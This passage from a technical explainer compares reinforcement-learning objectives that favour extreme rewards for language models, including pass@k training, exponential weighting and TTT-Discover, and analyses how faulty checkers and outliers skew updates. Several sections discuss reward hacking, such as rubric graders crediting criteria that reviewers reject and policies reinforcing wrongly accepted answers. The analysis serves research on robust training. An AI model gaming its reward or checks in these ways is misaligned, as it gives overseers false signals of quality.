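| Clipping each mini-batch | Gradients before they are combined | The influence of one mini-batch | Changes the direction of the average update |
| PPO's clip | Likelihood ratios after the first step | Further movement in the direction the advantage favours | Removes the gradient of tokens past the limit |
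| ABC-GRPO | Likelihood ratios after the first step | The ratio's effect for either sign of advantage | Also removes pushes that would correct an earlier overshoot |
| CFPO | Likelihood ratios after the first step | No fixed limit; it pulls ratios back towards 1 ± ε | Weakens ordinary updates inside the range |

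## Training comparisons: objectives that favour extreme rewards

Shrinking extreme rewards makes sense if most of them are errors or noise, but in search and discovery, the goal may be to find a single rare, high-reward answer. Suppose one approach to a problem always earns 1, while another earns 20 in 1% of attempts and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.2, so ordinary training moves the policy towards it. But 512 attempts at the second approach have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one answer worth 20. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) state in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* that if the goal is one record-breaking solution, the policy's average reward can be very low as long as it breaks the record once.

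### One correct answer among sixteen

Suppose a checker passes one of 16 answers to a hard prompt. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, so GRPO gives the passing answer an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.87 and every other answer −0.26. A faulty scorer that gives 1,000 to one of 16 worthless answers and 0 to the rest produces the same advantages.

If the checker passes a wrong answer, the raw rewards are identical to those of a real success, so no statistic of the rewards alone can distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires other information, such as a second check or the checker's past error rate.

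### Training on the top fraction of answers

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, introduced a risk-seeking policy gradient for problems where only the best result counts. It maximises the average reward of the top fraction ε of answers:

J = E[ R | R ≥ R_ε ],

where R_ε is the reward that a fraction ε of answers reach or exceed. In a batch of N answers, each one above the threshold gets the weight (R − R_ε)/(εN), and the rest get zero.

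The researchers trained a small recurrent network to write formulas that fit a dataset. On 12 standard test formulas, with 100 random seeds each, their method recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary policy gradient. The best of the other methods, which trains on a stored list of the best formulas so far, reached 75.2%. On one test formula whose rewards they plotted, the ordinary gradient ended with a higher average reward, but its best formula was worse.

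An outlier barely moves the threshold but can dominate the weights, which are the amounts by which scores exceed the threshold. If 511 of 512 scores are standard normal, the other is 1,000, and ε = 5%, the threshold is about 1.6. The outlier exceeds it by 998, while the 25 or so other answers above it exceed it by about 10 in total. Dividing by εN instead of N also makes the outlier count 20 times as much as under the plain policy gradient. Petersen and colleagues avoid this problem because their reward lies between 0 and 1.

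They also added normally distributed noise to the reward on one test formula. Recovery stayed stable with the risk-seeking gradient but came to depend on chance with the stored list, which can keep an answer that scored high only because of the noise. The noise was light-tailed, so the test provides little evidence about rare, very large errors.

### Best-of-k objectives

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If each answer to a prompt passes with probability p, then

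pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,  ∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

For a single prompt, the pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient times a multiplier. At k = 8, the multiplier is 5.1 when one answer in 16 passes and 0.06 when half pass, so training for pass@k gives more weight to hard prompts. For graded rewards, the corresponding objective is max@k, the expected highest reward among k answers.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) estimates these gradients from n ≥ k answers by averaging over every subset of size k. In the paper's language-model trials, an answer earns credit in a subset only for raising the maximum reward above the best of the other k − 1 answers. With pass/fail rewards, a correct answer therefore earns credit only in subsets that contain no other correct answer.

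The table compares an answer that is the only one of 16 to pass with an answer that is one of four to pass. The last row uses a method designed for graded rewards, which is described below.

| Method | Lone pass | Each failing answer beside it | One of four passes | Lone pass relative to one of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average of the others | +1.00 | −0.07 | +0.80 | 1.25 |
| GRPO | +3.87 | −0.26 | +1.73 | 2.2 |
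| Pass@8 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.06 | 8.1 |
| Exponential weights, adaptive β | +13.3 | −0.47 | +2.8 | 4.7 |

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B with 16 answers per prompt. The mathematics and coding scores come from held-out problems, and the last two columns come from held-out grid puzzles in an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Objective | Maths, pass@1 | Maths, pass@16 | Coding, pass@1 | Coding, pass@16 | Puzzles, pass@1 | Puzzles, pass@16 |
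|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 22.2 | 42.6 | 37.7 | 61.0 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Pass@8 | 20.7 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 71.9 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
| Pass@16 | 19.5 | 44.8 | 34.4 | 66.4 | 6.0 | 10.2 |

On mathematics and coding, training for pass@8 lowered single-attempt scores by one or two points relative to ordinary training but raised sixteen-attempt scores by much more. On the puzzles, where ordinary training stalled, training for pass@8 improved even single-attempt scores. Switching the training objective from pass@8 to pass@1 after 1,500 steps kept a gain in pass@k at every k above 1 without lowering pass@1.

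Training for pass@16 did worse than training for pass@8, even when the test allowed 16 attempts. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to higher variance, since a group of 16 answers contains only one subset of size 16. Under their credit rule, a pass/fail group then contributes to training only if exactly one answer is correct. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that learning for max@k is in general k times more demanding than ordinary reinforcement learning.

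Walder and Karkhanis's estimator did less well in a later comparison. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with 8 answers per prompt, using the fraction of tests passed as the reward. Training with Walder and Karkhanis's estimator lowered the model's max@128 on all five coding benchmarks. The estimator assumes fresh samples, but these runs reused each batch three times. Bagirov and colleagues' own version, which corrects for small changes in the likelihood ratios, raised max@128 on all five benchmarks, by 0.8 to 9.1 points.

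Bounded rewards matter here because a single erroneous reward can produce a very large credit. In the earlier group of eight, with rewards from 0.1 to 0.8, the max@4 credit is 0.10 for the top answer and 0.05 for the 0.7 answer. If an error raises the top reward to 100, the top answer's credit rises to 49.7, while the 0.7 answer's credit stays at exactly 0.05. Comparisons among the ordinary answers are unaffected, but nothing limits the top answer's credit. Neither team faced this problem, because pass/fail rewards and the fraction of tests passed cannot exceed 1.

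### Exponential weights for discovery

Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a model on a single problem while it tries to solve it, a method they call TTT-Discover. The objective is

J_β = log E[e^(βR)],

and its gradient gives each answer the weight e^(βR)/E[e^(βR)]. Subtracting 1 from this weight gives the advantage, before a KL penalty. As β approaches zero, J_β/β approaches the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same exponential form to encourage exploration.

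Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to choose one β for every task. A large β made early training unstable, and a small one made the advantages vanish later, when improvements became tiny. They therefore set β separately for each group, so that the weights have a KL divergence of ln 2 from equal weights. If the rewards are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, β is about 1.18/σ, and an answer whose reward is two standard deviations above the mean gets about five times the average weight.

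The method also starts new attempts from earlier solutions, favouring those that have led to high rewards. The trials used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with 50 steps of 512 attempts each. The table gives the fastest kernel from one run of each version on a GPU programming competition, timed by the team's own evaluator. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Reuses earlier solutions | Fastest kernel (microseconds) |
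|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | yes | 1,203 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| No training | yes | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | no | 5,274 |
| Average reward | no | 5,329 |
| No training, 25,600 independent attempts | no | 5,352 |

The exponential objective made a large difference only when combined with reuse, and reuse mattered even more. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because each version was run only once, on one task, and the researchers say further tuning could improve the weaker versions.

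Results on other problems were mixed. TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound for Erdős' minimum overlap problem, a question in number theory, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The untrained model reached 0.380906 with 25,600 attempts, so extra sampling explains part of that gain. On a second autocorrelation inequality and a second kernel competition, the method did not beat the best existing result.

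One outlier can still dominate the update under the adaptive β, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that it prevents a few outliers from doing so. In a group of 64, one answer can hold at most 31% of the total weight, however large its reward. An answer at that limit has an advantage of +27.8 after the baseline is subtracted, while each of the other 63 has −0.31. If the score functions are perpendicular and equally long, the outlier supplies 99% of the squared length of the group's gradient, compared with 98% under GRPO. The outlier also nearly removes the differences in weight between ordinary answers. With one reward of 100 and the rest between 0 and 1, β falls to about 0.034, and an answer worth 0.7 gets only 2% more weight than one worth 0.1.

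A false record can also misdirect the search, because the reuse rule ranks each earlier solution by the best reward reached from it. An exploration bonus for less-visited solutions only partly offsets this.

TTT-Discover relies on good checks. Solutions that fail validity tests earn zero reward, and anyone can recompute the bound that a mathematical construction proves. For other problems, TTT-Discover tested its final solutions outside the training loop, on official competition servers or on held-out biological data. If the final test catches a false record, the error wastes the cost of a run, about $500, but does not become a false discovery. A chatbot's developer lacks this protection because users receive the policy itself, with whatever it has learned.

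An accurate score can still leave out important aspects of a kernel's performance. The competition's organisers confirmed that the winning kernel met the stated numerical tolerances, but warned that its lower precision could cause instability in full workloads.

Favouring high rewards can also narrow the search. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* that TTT-Discover soon settled on a few kinds of algorithm. They train five small sets of added weights on one model and reward answers on which the resulting versions disagree. On Qwen3-8B, this kept the solutions more varied and raised the maximum reward on three of four mathematical tasks. The bonus encourages exploration without needing an extreme reward, but the method still depends on a deterministic program to check the answers. Riaz and colleagues clip the standardised disagreement at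 ±3, but with groups of eight it never reaches that limit.

### How likely an extreme reward is to be real

Whether to favour or limit extreme rewards depends mainly on the probability h that such a reward is real. If reinforcing a real success is worth G and reinforcing an error costs L, favouring extreme rewards pays when

hG > (1 − h)L.

For a pass/fail checker that never fails a correct answer, h = s/(s + (1 − s)f), where s is the fraction of answers that are correct and f is the fraction of incorrect answers that the checker passes. The table uses f = 1%.

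| Correct answers | Share of passes that are correct | Gradient multiplier under pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.06 |
| 1 in 16 | 87% | 4.7 |
| 1% | 50% | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 7.4 |

Best-of-k training thus puts the most weight on prompts where a pass is least likely to be a real success. In the last row, reinforcing every pass is justified only if the benefit of a real success is at least ten times the harm of an error.

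Training can then widen a small initial imbalance. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) models a checker that gives correct and wrongly accepted answers the same reward. In the simple policy with one logit per answer, following the exact gradient for one true and one false answer gives

d/dt log(π_false/π_true) = (π_false − π_true)(1 − p),

where p is their combined probability. The answer that starts out more common pulls further ahead, although both earn the same reward. For a single prompt, replacing the average reward with pass@k changes only the speed.

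Few direct measurements of h for extreme rewards appear to exist. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the closest, using a language model to grade answers against lists of criteria. Before training, the stronger of two graders agreed with a reference panel on 92% of judgements. Among the criteria it newly credited during training, the panel rejected 15–21% on medical prompts and 19–28% on science prompts. The two kinds of rate have different denominators, but selecting for new credit should raise the share of errors in this way. These are ordinary gains in credit, so the error rate among extreme rewards could be higher or lower.

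### Rechecking the highest scores

A developer can raise h by rescoring the top answers before the update. Suppose true quality and measurement noise are independent standard normal variables. The highest of 512 scores then averages about 4.3, half of which is noise. Scoring that answer again with fresh noise gives about 2.15 on average, which matches its average true quality. The new score should replace the old one, because averaging the two would keep half of the error. Rescoring the top eight answers adds only 1.6% to the number of evaluations.

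Catching a systematic fault, such as the one in the GPU timer, takes a checker with different weaknesses. In the last row of the table, suppose a second checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the errors that the first one missed. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 9% to 67%. A third checker with the same error rate, independent of the second's, raises it to 98%. If the added checkers miss the same errors as the first, the share stays at 9%.

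Neither Petersen and colleagues nor Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare training with and without rechecking the top answers, so their results do not show how much rechecking would improve learning. Rechecking only high-scoring answers also misses correct ones that the first checker wrongly failed, and on the hardest prompts these may be the only correct answers.
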